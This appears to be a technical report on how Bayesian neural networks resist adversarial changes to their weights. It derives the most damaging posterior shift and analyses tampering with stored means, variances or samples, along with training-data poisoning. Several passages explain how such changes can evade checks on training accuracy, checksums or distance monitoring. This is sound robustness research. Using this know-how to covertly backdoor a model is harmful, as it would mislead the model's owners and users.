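# Adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural networks to perturbations in weight space

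## Posteriors over weights and what it means to perturb them

A neural network classifier is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into a score for each class. Its weights are the numbers that determine the function, and ordinary training finds one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions from many weight settings, so its answer is less certain when those predictions disagree.

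Most research on the robustness of Bayesian neural networks is about whether averaging predictions over the posterior helps against small malicious changes to the input. An attacker can also change the weights, directly in a file or in memory, or indirectly through the training data. Results about altered inputs do not show whether a distribution over weights reveals such changes or protects against them.

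### From prior to prediction

The smallest useful example is a single logistic neuron with two weights. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian neural networks*, a set of course notes inspired by David MacKay's textbook, also starts from a single neuron. For an input $x=(x_1,x_2)$ and weights $w=(w_1,w_2)$, the probability of class 1 is

$$p(y=1\mid x,w)=\sigma(w\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

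Class 1 has score $w\cdot x$, and class 0 has a fixed score of zero. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it equals $w\cdot x$ for an input in class 1. A negative margin means the input is misclassified.

Before any data arrive, a prior $p(w)$ describes which weights are plausible. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance $1/\alpha$ for every weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that the weights $w$ assign to the labels in the training set $D$. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, which Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, write in the form

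$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

To classify a new input $x^*$, one averages over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive, and in practice a finite number $S$ of draws $w_s$ stands in for the integral:

$$p(y\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x^*,w_s).$$

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) explains that the usual training loss with weight decay equals the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant. Ordinary training therefore looks for the highest point of the posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting, and puts all the probability there. Experiments on the weights of ordinary networks are relevant to Bayesian ones because they cover the special case where the distribution over weights has no spread.

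For example, a training set might have 50 points at $(1,1)$ and 50 at $(-1,-1)$. The first group should be class 1 and the second class 0, but 11 of the 100 labels are wrong. With $\alpha=1$, the MAP setting is very close to $(1,1)$. The two features are always equal, so the likelihood depends only on the sum $w_1+w_2$. The data fix this sum fairly tightly but carry no information about the difference $w_1-w_2$, whose posterior is just the prior. A Gaussian fitted at the peak has a standard deviation of 0.21 in the direction where both weights rise together, and 1.00 in the direction where one rises as the other falls.

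The test inputs $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$ both truly belong to class 1, and the MAP weights give each a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Averaging over the Gaussian leaves the first at 0.88 but lowers the second to 0.81, because weights that make the same predictions on all the training data make different predictions for $(2,0)$. Charnock and colleagues call the uncertainty from these differences epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce it. Noise in the labels is aleatoric, and no amount of data removes it.

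### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with hidden layers, so practitioners approximate it with either a tractable distribution or a set of samples. Five approximation methods recur in the robustness literature.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the weights a momentum, simulates their motion over the surface of the negative log posterior, and accepts or rejects each end point so that the samples converge to the exact posterior as the run gets longer. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) treats the method as the gold standard but highly impractical because of the computation it requires.

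Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions for the $q(w)$ that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between distributions) from $q$ to the posterior. The mean-field version uses a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight and no correlations. It needs only two numbers per weight, but it cannot represent the trade-off between $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the example above.

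The Laplace approximation takes a network trained in the usual way and centers a Gaussian at its MAP weights. The covariance is the inverse Hessian of the negative log posterior there. The standard deviations of 0.21 and 1.00 above come from this method. In deep networks the raw Hessian often fails to give a valid covariance, so practitioners substitute the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the second derivatives of the network's outputs.

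Dropout switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at test time and treats the resulting thinned networks as samples. An online demonstration, also called *Bayesian Neural Networks*, shows the weakness of this method. The user sets the dropout rate, and raising it widens the predictive band even with no new data.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained independently from different random starting points. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) observes that its members can settle in different peaks of the posterior. The Laplace approximation and most methods that need little compute describe the region around a single peak. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that ensembles lack a fully Bayesian interpretation. They still matter here because an attacker who gains access to an ensemble finds a short list of weight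 vectors instead of the means and variances of a Gaussian posterior.

### Changing an input and changing the weights

An adversarial input leaves the classifier alone. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, define the worst one as the point within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x^*$ that maximises the loss $L$ averaged over the posterior:

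$$\tilde x=\arg\max_{\lVert \tilde x-x^*\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[L(\tilde x,w)\big].$$

An adversarial weight change is a shift $\delta$ of the weights, within some allowed set $A$, that maximises $L(x^*,w+\delta)$ for a fixed input $x^*$. In the logistic example, weight and input perturbations look almost interchangeable because the score $w\cdot x$ is symmetric in $w$ and $x$. But unlike an altered image, which affects one prediction, altered weights stay in place and affect the prediction for every input. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed therefore has to preserve the classifier's behaviour wherever the owner is likely to check.

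Shifting the MAP weights $(1,1)$ by $(-1.1,+1.1)$ gives $(-0.1,\,2.1)$. The score at $(2,0)$ falls from 2 to −0.2, so the classifier gets that input wrong, but the weights still sum to 2 and it still gets 89 of the 100 training labels right. Shifting by $(-1.1,-1.1)$ instead gives $(-0.1,-0.1)$ and the same score at $(2,0)$, but the classifier now matches only 11 training labels. Checking training accuracy would therefore reveal the second shift but not the first. An adversarial model is a weight setting, like $(-0.1,\,2.1)$, that fits the training data about as well as the original but contradicts its prediction on a chosen input.

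### Three places where a change can enter

The attacker may alter one sampled weight vector. To target the change, the attacker must know the architecture, the sampled weights and the input, and must be able to write to memory during the prediction. A system with a Gaussian posterior discards each draw after use, so the attacker must repeat the attack for the next prediction. Averaging over $S$ draws also means that changing one of them moves a class probability by at most $1/S$. If ten draws average 0.81 for the correct class, altering three still leaves at least 0.51, so the attacker must alter at least a fourth to change the predicted class. The same bound holds for a deep ensemble or a stored set of Monte Carlo samples, but there the altered vector persists from one prediction to the next.

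Altering the stored parameters of the approximate posterior takes less effort. Miani distinguishes the network's weights from the mean and covariance of the Gaussian from which they are drawn. This distinction matters to an attacker because one write to the saved means shifts every later draw by the same amount, so taking more draws gives no protection. The attacker must know the architecture and the stored means, and also the variances if the change is to look small relative to the posterior's spread. One-time write access to the model file is enough to make the change.

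Changing only the variances has less effect, at least in the logistic example. Increasing them moves the predicted probability from 0.81 towards 0.5 but never past it, because the score remains symmetrically distributed around a positive mean. The classifier becomes less confident, but its prediction stays the same. This is not guaranteed for a network with hidden layers, because its scores are not linear in its weights.

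An attacker can tamper with the training data without access to the weights, but must control some of the examples or labels and know enough about the model, the prior and the inference method to predict where the posterior will move. In the running example, two extra points at $(2,0)$ with the label 0 are enough to give that input a score just below zero under the new MAP weights, because the original data did not constrain the weights in that direction and only the prior did. A checksum on the model file would detect altered means but not this attack, because the owner computed the posterior correctly from bad data. An unlucky sample of honest data can have the same effect.

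### How large is a weight change?

Any claim that a small change causes an error needs a measure of size. For images, a bound on pixel changes corresponds at least roughly to what a viewer would notice. For weights, the obvious measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, but it has a serious defect.

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, give a two-weight example:

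$$f(x)=w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)=\frac{w_1}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w_2x)\quad\text{for any } c>0.$$

The settings $(w_1,w_2)=(1,1)$ and $(0.01,\,100)$ compute the same function, though they lie 99 units apart. Subtracting 0.02 from $w_1$ shrinks the first network's output by 2 per cent but changes the sign of the second's. So a large Euclidean change in the weights can have no effect, and the same small change can be harmless in one network and ruinous in another that computes the same function. Scaling one layer of a deep network up and the next one down has the same result.

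In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry to argue against explaining generalization by flatness, which is how little the training loss rises when the weights move a given distance. Scaling one layer by $c$ and the next by $1/c$ divides the curvature of the loss in the first layer's weights by $c^2$ and multiplies it by $c^2$ in the second's. They could therefore make a minimum as sharp as they liked without changing any predictions. Their result concerns ordinary networks, but it applies directly to any Bayesian method that computes its posterior covariance from this curvature.

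Mahalanobis distance is one alternative. It measures a shift $\delta$ in posterior standard deviations and takes correlations into account:

$$d_M(\delta)=\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the approximate posterior. The two shifts from the running example have the same Euclidean length, 1.56. Their Mahalanobis distances under the Laplace approximation are 1.56 for $(-1.1,+1.1)$, the one that a check on the training set would miss, and 7.3 for $(-1.1,-1.1)$. The measure thus separates a change that the data leave open from one that they contradict. For a Gaussian posterior there is even a formula for the shift that does the most damage at a given Mahalanobis distance.

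Whether a shift in the weights is large relative to the posterior depends on how many weights there are. The mean squared Mahalanobis distance of a posterior draw from the centre equals the number of weights, as Miani derives when computing the entropy of a Gaussian. With two weights, a typical draw lies about 1.4 from the centre, so the shift at 1.56 is ordinary. With a million weights, a typical draw lies about 1,000 away, and a shift of distance 3 is tiny by comparison. Posterior density (the height of the distribution at one point) is still highest at the centre, but almost none of the posterior mass (the probability of a whole region) lies near it.

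Mahalanobis distance solves the rescaling problem only if the covariance changes along with the weights. *On the error in Laplace approximations of high-dimensional integrals* (2018) notes that Laplace approximations are invariant to linear changes of coordinates, but this requires re-expressing the prior as well as the likelihood. Practitioners usually keep the same prior variance for every weight. The data's contribution to $\Sigma^{-1}$ then changes with the rescaling, but the prior's contribution $\alpha I$ does not, so, as Roy and colleagues point out, the covariance depends on which of the equivalent weight settings the optimiser reached.

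The distance also depends on how one approximated the posterior. A mean-field Gaussian fitted to the Laplace posterior of the running example has a standard deviation of 0.29 for each weight and no correlation, so the stealthy shift and the blatant one are both at a distance of 5.3. The formula does not apply to a deep ensemble of five networks without an added assumption, because five points vary in at most four directions and $\Sigma$ therefore has no inverse.

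Roy and colleagues instead measure distance by how much the network's outputs change on the training inputs. Two rescaled copies of a network are then at distance zero, as they should be, if a smooth path of such copies connects them. But the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-0.1,\,2.1)$, which agree on every training point, are also at distance zero, although they disagree on $(2,0)$.

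## The most damaging direction under a Gaussian posterior

Suppose an attacker wants the network to misclassify one chosen input and can shift the weights by at most a fixed Mahalanobis distance. If the posterior is Gaussian and the margin is linear in the weights, a short formula gives the best shift using only the posterior covariance and the gradient of the margin.

### Deriving the worst shift

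Let the posterior be $N(\mu,\Sigma)$, and write the margin on the chosen input as

$$m(w)=m_0+g\cdot(w-\mu),$$

where $m_0$ is the margin at the posterior mean and $g$ is its gradient with respect to the weights. For the logistic neuron this is exact, and $g$ is simply the input. For a deep network it is a first-order approximation around $\mu$. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) derives the distribution of the class scores under the same approximation. Their mean is the network's output at $\mu$ and their covariance is $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, where the Jacobian $J$ holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. The gradient $g$ is then the row of $J$ for the correct class minus the row for its rival.

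A shift $\delta$ changes the margin by $g\cdot\delta$. The attacker wants this number as negative as possible while keeping $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta\le r^2$. Substituting $\delta=\Sigma^{1/2}u$ turns the allowed ellipsoid into an ordinary ball, $\lVert u\rVert\le r$, and the change in margin becomes $(\Sigma^{1/2}g)\cdot u$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is lowest when $u$ has length $r$ and points directly away from $\Sigma^{1/2}g$. In the original coordinates,

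$$\delta^*=-\,r\,\frac{\Sigma g}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g},\qquad m(\mu+\delta^*)=m_0-r\,s.$$

The quantity $s$ is also the posterior standard deviation of the margin, because the margin of a random posterior draw is Gaussian with mean $m_0$ and variance $g^{\top}\Sigma g$. Moving the weights by one unit of Mahalanobis distance therefore reduces the margin by at most one standard deviation. The class flips at distance $r^*=m_0/s$ along the most damaging direction, and a fraction $\Phi(-m_0/s)$ of posterior draws misclassify the input, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

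Structural engineers use the same ratio to judge whether a beam will hold. *Slides on FOSM and FORM* (2024) defines the reliability index $\beta$ as the mean safety margin divided by its standard deviation, which gives a failure probability of $\Phi(-\beta)$.

With more than two classes, the attacker computes the ratio for every rival class and picks the one with the smallest ratio, which may not be the runner-up. A rival 4 points behind with $s=1$ needs a shift of 4 to catch up, but one 6 points behind with $s=3$ needs a shift of only 2.

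### Flat for the training data, steep for the test input

Under the Laplace approximation, $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the Hessian $H$ of the negative log posterior. Let $\xi_j$ be the eigenvectors of $H$ and $\lambda_j$ its eigenvalues, which measure the curvature in each direction. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, write the variance of a prediction as a sum over these directions:

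$$s^2=g^{\top}H^{-1}g=\sum_j\frac{(\xi_j\cdot g)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

A direction adds a lot to this sum if the test prediction is steep along it (large $\xi_j\cdot g$) and the training loss is flat along it (small $\lambda_j$). The worst shift has a component proportional to $(\xi_j\cdot g)/\lambda_j$ along each $\xi_j$, so it also favors these directions.

The generalized Gauss–Newton matrix shows where the flatness comes from. In the form that *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* uses, each training input contributes its own Jacobian $J_n$ and a matrix $\Lambda_n$, the curvature of the loss in the class scores. With the prior added, the curvature along a shift is

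$$\delta^{\top}H\delta=\sum_n (J_n\delta)^{\top}\Lambda_n(J_n\delta)+\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

If a shift does not change the scores of any training inputs, only the prior term remains. For a two-class model, $\Lambda_n$ is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.11 for a training point to which the model assigns probability 0.88, but only 0.001 for one at 0.999. Training points that the network fits with high confidence therefore do little to constrain the weights.

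In the two-weight example from the previous section, the curvature is 22 in the direction where both weights rise together and 1 where one rises as the other falls. For the test input $(2,0)$ this gives $s=1.45$. The margin of 2 falls to zero at $r^*=1.38$, with the shift $(-1,\,+0.91)$, and about 8 per cent of posterior draws misclassify the input. An attacker who ignored the covariance and followed the gradient would subtract 1 from the first weight. That change has a smaller Euclidean length (1.00 against 1.35), but its Mahalanobis distance is 3.4 because it also lowers the score of every training point in class 1. For the test input $(1,1)$, which resembles the training data, $r^*$ is 6.6.

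*Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) proves that the predictive variance of the linearised Laplace approximation is positive and bounded at every training input, and relates the bound to the largest and smallest singular values of the training-set Jacobian. At a new input, the training data may not reduce the variance at all, so the only general limit is $s^2\le\lVert g\rVert^2/\alpha$, which comes from the prior.

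This dependence on the prior is a weakness of the method. In the two-weight example, keeping the mean at $(1,1)$ and lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 in the covariance leaves the damaging change in the weights almost the same but cuts its Mahalanobis distance from 1.38 to 0.14, even though the attack is no easier. Madras and colleagues raise a related objection to inverse-Hessian methods. When the data do not determine a prediction, some eigenvalues are close to zero and the terms $1/\lambda_j$ become very large.

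Their own score drops those factors. It projects $g$ onto the flat directions and takes the length of the result. This length equals the largest first-order change in the prediction that a shift of unit Euclidean length within those directions can cause. They tested the score by training twenty ordinary networks from different random seeds on each of four tabular datasets. The correlation between the score and the spread of the twenty predictions ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. The experiment involved no attacker, but it suggests that curvature around one trained network carries information about how much the predictions of equally good networks differ.

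### A worked example with 10,000 weights

A hypothetical example shows how much high dimension matters. It uses a Gaussian posterior over $d=10{,}000$ weights and an input with margin $m_0=4$ and $s=1$. The numbers below come from the formulas above, not from a trained network.

The worst shift flips the class at $r=4$. A shift of the same Mahalanobis length in a random direction typically moves the margin by only about 0.04, because a random direction in 10,000 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the worst direction. The typical cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{d}=0.01$. To move the margin by 4, a random shift would typically need a Mahalanobis length of about 400.

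An ordinary posterior draw lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}=100$ from the mean, 25 times as far as the attack. But only its component along the worst direction affects how this input is classified, and that component follows a standard normal distribution, so the draw flips the class with probability $\Phi(-4)\approx0.00003$.

The flipped weights have a higher posterior density than a typical draw. At Mahalanobis distance $r$ from the mean, the log density of a Gaussian is $r^2/2$ below its peak. The flipped weights are therefore 8 nats below the peak (one nat is a factor of $e$ in density), while a typical draw is about 5,000 nats below it.

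| Weight setting | Distance from the mean | Change in margin | Log density below the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-direction shift | 4 | −4 | 8 nats |
| Random shift of equal length | 4 | about ±0.04 | 8 nats |
| Typical posterior draw | about 100 | about ±1 | about 5,000 nats |

An attacker can find weights that misclassify the input even though their posterior density is far higher than that of almost any sample from the posterior. The owner would be unlikely to discover this by random sampling, because on average only about one draw in 30,000 misclassifies the input.

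### Why high density and tiny mass coexist

The probability mass of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions there is almost no volume near the mode. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) illustrates this with a grid of boxes around the mode. The central box has two neighbours in one dimension, eight in two and $3^D-1$ in $D$ dimensions, which is 59,048 for $D=10$. The density falls with distance from the mode while the volume grows, so their product is large only in a thin shell, the typical set, where almost every draw lands.

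In the example, nearly all draws lie between 97 and 103 from the mean. The ball of radius 4 around the mean, which contains the posterior's peak and reaches the nearest weights that flip the prediction, holds about $10^{-11{,}800}$ of the posterior mass. The draws that misclassify the input are also about 100 from the mean, with a component of about −4.2 in the damaging direction, so they are far from the attacker's solution.

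A typical draw from a Gaussian posterior can lie far from the mode even with only 24 parameters. *Investigating the Hard State of MAXI J1820+070* (2024), an astrophysics paper on a black hole, puts such a draw 4.8 standard deviations from the mode. The draw's $\chi^2$, a measure of misfit, is about 23 higher than that of the best fit.

Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this shell a "soap-bubble" and blame it for the poor training of large mean-field networks. They replace the Gaussian for each layer with a distribution whose radius is the absolute value of a single standard normal number, so that most draws stay close to the mean. In a network with about 15 million weights that diagnoses eye disease, the area under the ROC curve (50 per cent is chance) was 94.3 per cent with the radial posterior and 63.6 per cent with a standard mean-field one. Ad-hoc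 changes to training raised the mean-field result to 93.9 per cent. They did not test attacks, but the choice of distribution affects what counts as a small change. At $r=4$, a shift of one layer is well inside the soap bubble of a wide Gaussian layer but outside nearly all the draws of a radial one.

Density also depends on the coordinates used for the weights. Betancourt points out that density and volume change in opposite ways under a change of coordinates, so the typical set stays the same but the density does not. A linear rescaling preserves the gap of 8 nats, but a nonlinear one can alter it. The fraction of draws that misclassify the input is the same in any coordinates.

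The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality uses the error rate under Gaussian noise to bound the distance to the nearest error, even in nonlinear networks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies it to noisy images, but it holds equally for Gaussian weights with Mahalanobis distance. If a fraction $q<\tfrac12$ of posterior draws misclassify an input, some misclassifying weights lie within $\Phi^{-1}(1-q)$ of the mean, regardless of the architecture or number of weights. This bound is 2.3 for $q=0.01$ and 4.8 for $q=10^{-6}$.

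Equality holds when the errors fill a half-space, as they do under a linear margin. Any other shape with the same mass can only bring the nearest error closer. A close error is therefore not evidence of a large error mass, which must be measured separately in a nonlinear network. The inequality also doesn't help find the weights that produce the nearest error. In one image experiment, a gradient attack found an error at a distance of 0.159, while the half-space model predicted one at 0.081.

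### Altering one sample, the mean or the variances

Corrupting one of $K$ sampled networks changes the averaged probability by at most $1/K$ (see the previous section). If the worked example has two classes, the averaged probability of the correct class is about 0.97, and corrupting one of 100 networks cannot lower it below about 0.96.

Shifting the whole posterior by $r=4$ in the worst direction reduces every draw's margin by 4. The margins are then symmetric around zero and the averaged probability is 0.5, no matter how many networks the owner samples. Any further shift reverses the predicted class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the shifted Gaussian is $r^2/2$, or 8 nats.

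An owner who monitored how far sampled weights lie from the original mean would be unlikely to notice the shift. It raises the expected squared distance from 10,000 to 10,016, but the squared distance already varies between draws with a standard deviation of 141. But someone who knew the direction of the attack could tell from a single draw, with about 98 per cent accuracy, whether the posterior had moved.

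Random noise of length 100 does not swamp a shift of length 4, because only the noise along the attacked direction helps against the shift, and that has a standard deviation of 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes large random perturbations as able to "drown out" small adversarial ones, in a defence that adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes the most common prediction. The same mathematics applies to a Gaussian over weights. If a fraction $p>\tfrac12$ of draws give the correct class, no shift of the mean shorter than $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in Mahalanobis distance can change the majority. In the example, $p=\Phi(4)$, so the guarantee holds up to exactly 4, the distance at which the attack succeeds.

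Combined with the isoperimetric inequality, this gives a limited argument for averaging. Some network within distance $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of the posterior mean always makes an error, while the majority vote stays correct under every shift of the mean shorter than that. Changing the vote therefore takes at least as large a shift as making the single network at the mean err, and the two shifts are equal when the margin is linear. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to the weights of ordinary language models to certify that fine-tuning will not degrade them. This approach relies on the models performing well under the added noise.

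Changing the variances does something different. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier should average over its posterior and gave a simple approximation for the result, which "moderates" the output of the most probable weights. For two classes it is

$$p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

With $m_0=4$, raising $s$ from 1 to 10 lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.65, and $s=100$ lowers it to 0.52. Both this approximation and the exact average stay above 0.5 because of the symmetry described in the previous section.

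With three classes, inflated variances can change the predicted class even when the scores are linear. Suppose the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so that the first class is predicted with probability 0.58. If the attacker makes the variance of the second score very large, the second class gets nearly all the probability in half the draws and almost none in the rest, so its average probability approaches 0.50. The first class shares the probability in the remaining draws with the third, so its average falls to 0.37 and the network predicts the second class instead.

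### An exact result for one layer

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a closed form for ordinary networks that does not require the whole network to be linear. They allow changes to a single layer $N$ and split the network into the part before it, which turns the inputs $X$ into features $Z$, and the part after it, $h$, which turns the layer's output into class scores. For a chosen set of new scores $\tilde Y$ in place of the original $Y$, the change to the weight matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the summed squared entries) is

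$$\Delta W_N^*=\big(h^{-1}(\tilde Y)-h^{-1}(Y)\big)\,Z^{\dagger},$$

where $Z^{\dagger}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. The proof is short. Running the new scores backwards through $h$ gives the output that layer $N$ must produce. That leaves a linear equation for $\Delta W_N$, and the pseudoinverse picks out its smallest solution.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The later layers must be locally invertible at the current output, and the new scores must be within reach of that local inverse. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of zeroing them, can satisfy this. Ordinary ReLU does so only where the relevant values stay positive, and pooling layers reduce the result to an upper bound on the true minimum.
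- With several inputs, an exact solution exists only if the features allow the requested changes. Otherwise the formula gives a least-squares compromise.
- Only one layer changes. Evans and Tanner have no closed form for several layers at once, though they prove that allowing more layers to change can never increase the minimum.
- The formula minimises the change for one chosen set of scores. When $N$ is not the final layer, a different set of wrong scores might take less.

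For a single input with features $z$, the smallest change to the final layer's weights that removes a margin $m_0$ has norm $m_0/(\sqrt2\,\lVert z\rVert)$. This equals $m_0/s$ when the covariance is the identity matrix, because the margin's gradient with respect to those weights has length $\sqrt2\,\lVert z\rVert$.

The attacker can also require the scores of other inputs to stay fixed. The size of the weight change needed then depends only on the part of the chosen input's features that lies outside the span of the others. In the two-weight example, bringing the score at $(2,0)$ to zero while holding the training scores fixed gives the shift $(-1,+1)$, close to the posterior's worst direction of $(-1,+0.91)$. The two differ slightly because the posterior penalises changes to the training scores but still allows them, whereas the theorem applies only when those scores stay fixed.

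The change of variables above extends Evans and Tanner's argument, which does not cover Bayesian neural networks, to a Gaussian posterior over one layer. The linear equation is $A\delta=b$, where $\delta$ is the flattened weight change, $A$ maps it to the change in the layer's output, and $b$ is the required change. If $A\Sigma A^{\top}$ is invertible, the solution with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is $\delta=\Sigma A^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}b$. This solution relies on all the listed assumptions. It produces the required change in the network at the posterior mean, but does not change the margin of every sampled network by the same amount.

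To test the theorem, they trained a five-layer network with leaky ReLU on a synthetic problem with two input features and four classes. They then trained one layer at a time to misclassify a chosen point, with a penalty on the size of the change. The results at the three penalty strengths they report were:

| Layer | Norm from the formula | Smallest trained change that flipped the class | Largest trained change that failed |
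|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.091 |

No successful change was smaller than the formula's value. In the last two layers, training found a successful change within 7 per cent of that value, which is good evidence that the formula is close to the real minimum there. For layer 2, the gap between the largest failed change and the smallest successful one is too wide for us to conclude much.

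They also prove a looser bound for changes to several layers. If the scores never change by more than $L$ times the size of the weight change, where $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant, then flipping the class takes a weight change of at least $m_0/(\sqrt2\,L)$. They tested this on the image classifier ResNet18 by pruning it (setting some weights to zero) and following one image whose margin $m_0$ was 2.55. The bound ruled out a flip at 10 per cent pruning but not at 11 per cent, and the class changed at 17 per cent. By then the bound allowed the margin to change by about 73, nearly thirty times its original value. Some slack is unsurprising because pruning does not target the worst direction. The 10 per cent figure is also not proven, because the test estimated $L$ from derivatives at particular weights, which do not limit how fast the scores change further away.

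### Where the linear approximation fails

Large modern networks do not satisfy the invertibility condition, so for Microsoft's language model Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replaced the inverse with a linear approximation based on the Jacobian. They found later layers more sensitive than earlier ones, consistent with their results from compressing the model. They describe this version as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

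The linear approximation can overestimate or underestimate the shift needed to remove the margin. Suppose the margin is $w_1w_2$ and both weights equal 2. The gradient is $(2,2)$, so the linear formula predicts that a shift of Euclidean length 1.41 will remove the margin of 4. That shift leads to $(1,1)$, where the margin is still 1. The nearest points with zero margin, $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$, are 2 away. Products of this kind appear whenever an attacker changes two layers together.

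With ReLU, the linear formula can also miss an attack completely. For example, the margin $0.5-w_1\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2)$ has zero gradient at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-0.1$ because the unit is off, so the formula implies that no shift can lower the margin. But raising $w_2$ by 0.7 switches the unit on and lowers the margin to −0.1.

For a Bayesian neural network, the linear approximation also has to hold over very different distances. In the 10,000-weight example, it has to hold out to a distance of 4 for the attack, but out to about 100 for the estimate that 0.00003 of draws misclassify the input. The estimated size of the attack can therefore be accurate while the estimated fraction of draws is badly wrong. Roy and colleagues note that networks with weights sampled from a Laplace posterior are known to underfit severely, while the linearised model with the same Gaussian does not. If the linear approximation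 held at the distance of a typical draw, the sampled networks and the linearised model would make nearly the same predictions.

*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) finds that linearised predictions are often better calibrated, but warns that they can be poor for inputs far from the training data. The data also constrain the weights least at those inputs, so the formula gives the greatest vulnerability there.

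The choice of which quantity to linearise also matters. For a structure with a mean strength of 30 and a mean load of 20, *Slides on FOSM and FORM* gets a reliability index of 1.15 by linearising the difference between strength and load, but 0.92 by linearising the logarithm of their ratio, although both quantities reach zero at the same point. The discrepancy can be much larger for a classifier. In the two-class version of the worked example, linearising the difference in class scores gives the correct distance of 4, but linearising the difference in class probabilities gives 27, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at a score of 4.

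Engineers remove this ambiguity by linearising at a point on the failure surface instead of at the mean. In a nonlinear network, nobody knows where that surface is in advance, so an attacker has to search for it and recompute the gradient along the way.

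## How a finite sample can put the posterior on the wrong side

The attacks in the previous section start from a posterior mean that classifies the chosen input correctly. But the mean is estimated from a finite training set, so it misclassifies some inputs even before the weights are perturbed. A linear classifier with Gaussian data is simple enough to calculate how often this happens, and how much worse it gets when an adversary chooses the input. The calculations for this model are original to this report.

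### An input fixed in advance

Suppose inputs of class +1 follow $N(\theta^*,\sigma^2I)$ and those of class −1 follow $N(-\theta^*,\sigma^2I)$. Multiplying each training input by its label gives $z_i=y_ix_i\sim N(\theta^*,\sigma^2I)$ for both classes. The classifier has weights $\theta$ and predicts the sign of $x\cdot\theta$, so its margin on an input of class +1 is $x\cdot\theta$. The true weights $\theta^*$ give the best possible classifier.

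A flat prior treats every weight vector as equally plausible, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert z_i-\theta\rVert^2\Big)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{n}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\theta-\bar z\rVert^2\Big).$$

The second step works because the sum of the squared distances from $\theta$ to the points equals $n$ times the squared distance from $\theta$ to their mean $\bar z$, plus a constant, so the posterior is $N(\bar z,\sigma^2I/n)$.

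The sample mean varies from one training set to the next and follows $N(\theta^*,\sigma^2I/n)$. Now fix an input $x$ of length 1 in class +1 before collecting any data, and let $m=x\cdot\theta^*>0$ be its true margin. The margin at the posterior mean, $x\cdot\bar z$, is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the probability that the posterior mean misclassifies $x$ is

$$\Pr(x\cdot\bar z<0)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right).$$

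For $m=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$ this gives:

| Training examples | Average margin in posterior standard deviations | Probability that the posterior mean is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 100 | 1 | 16% |
| 400 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 0.003% |

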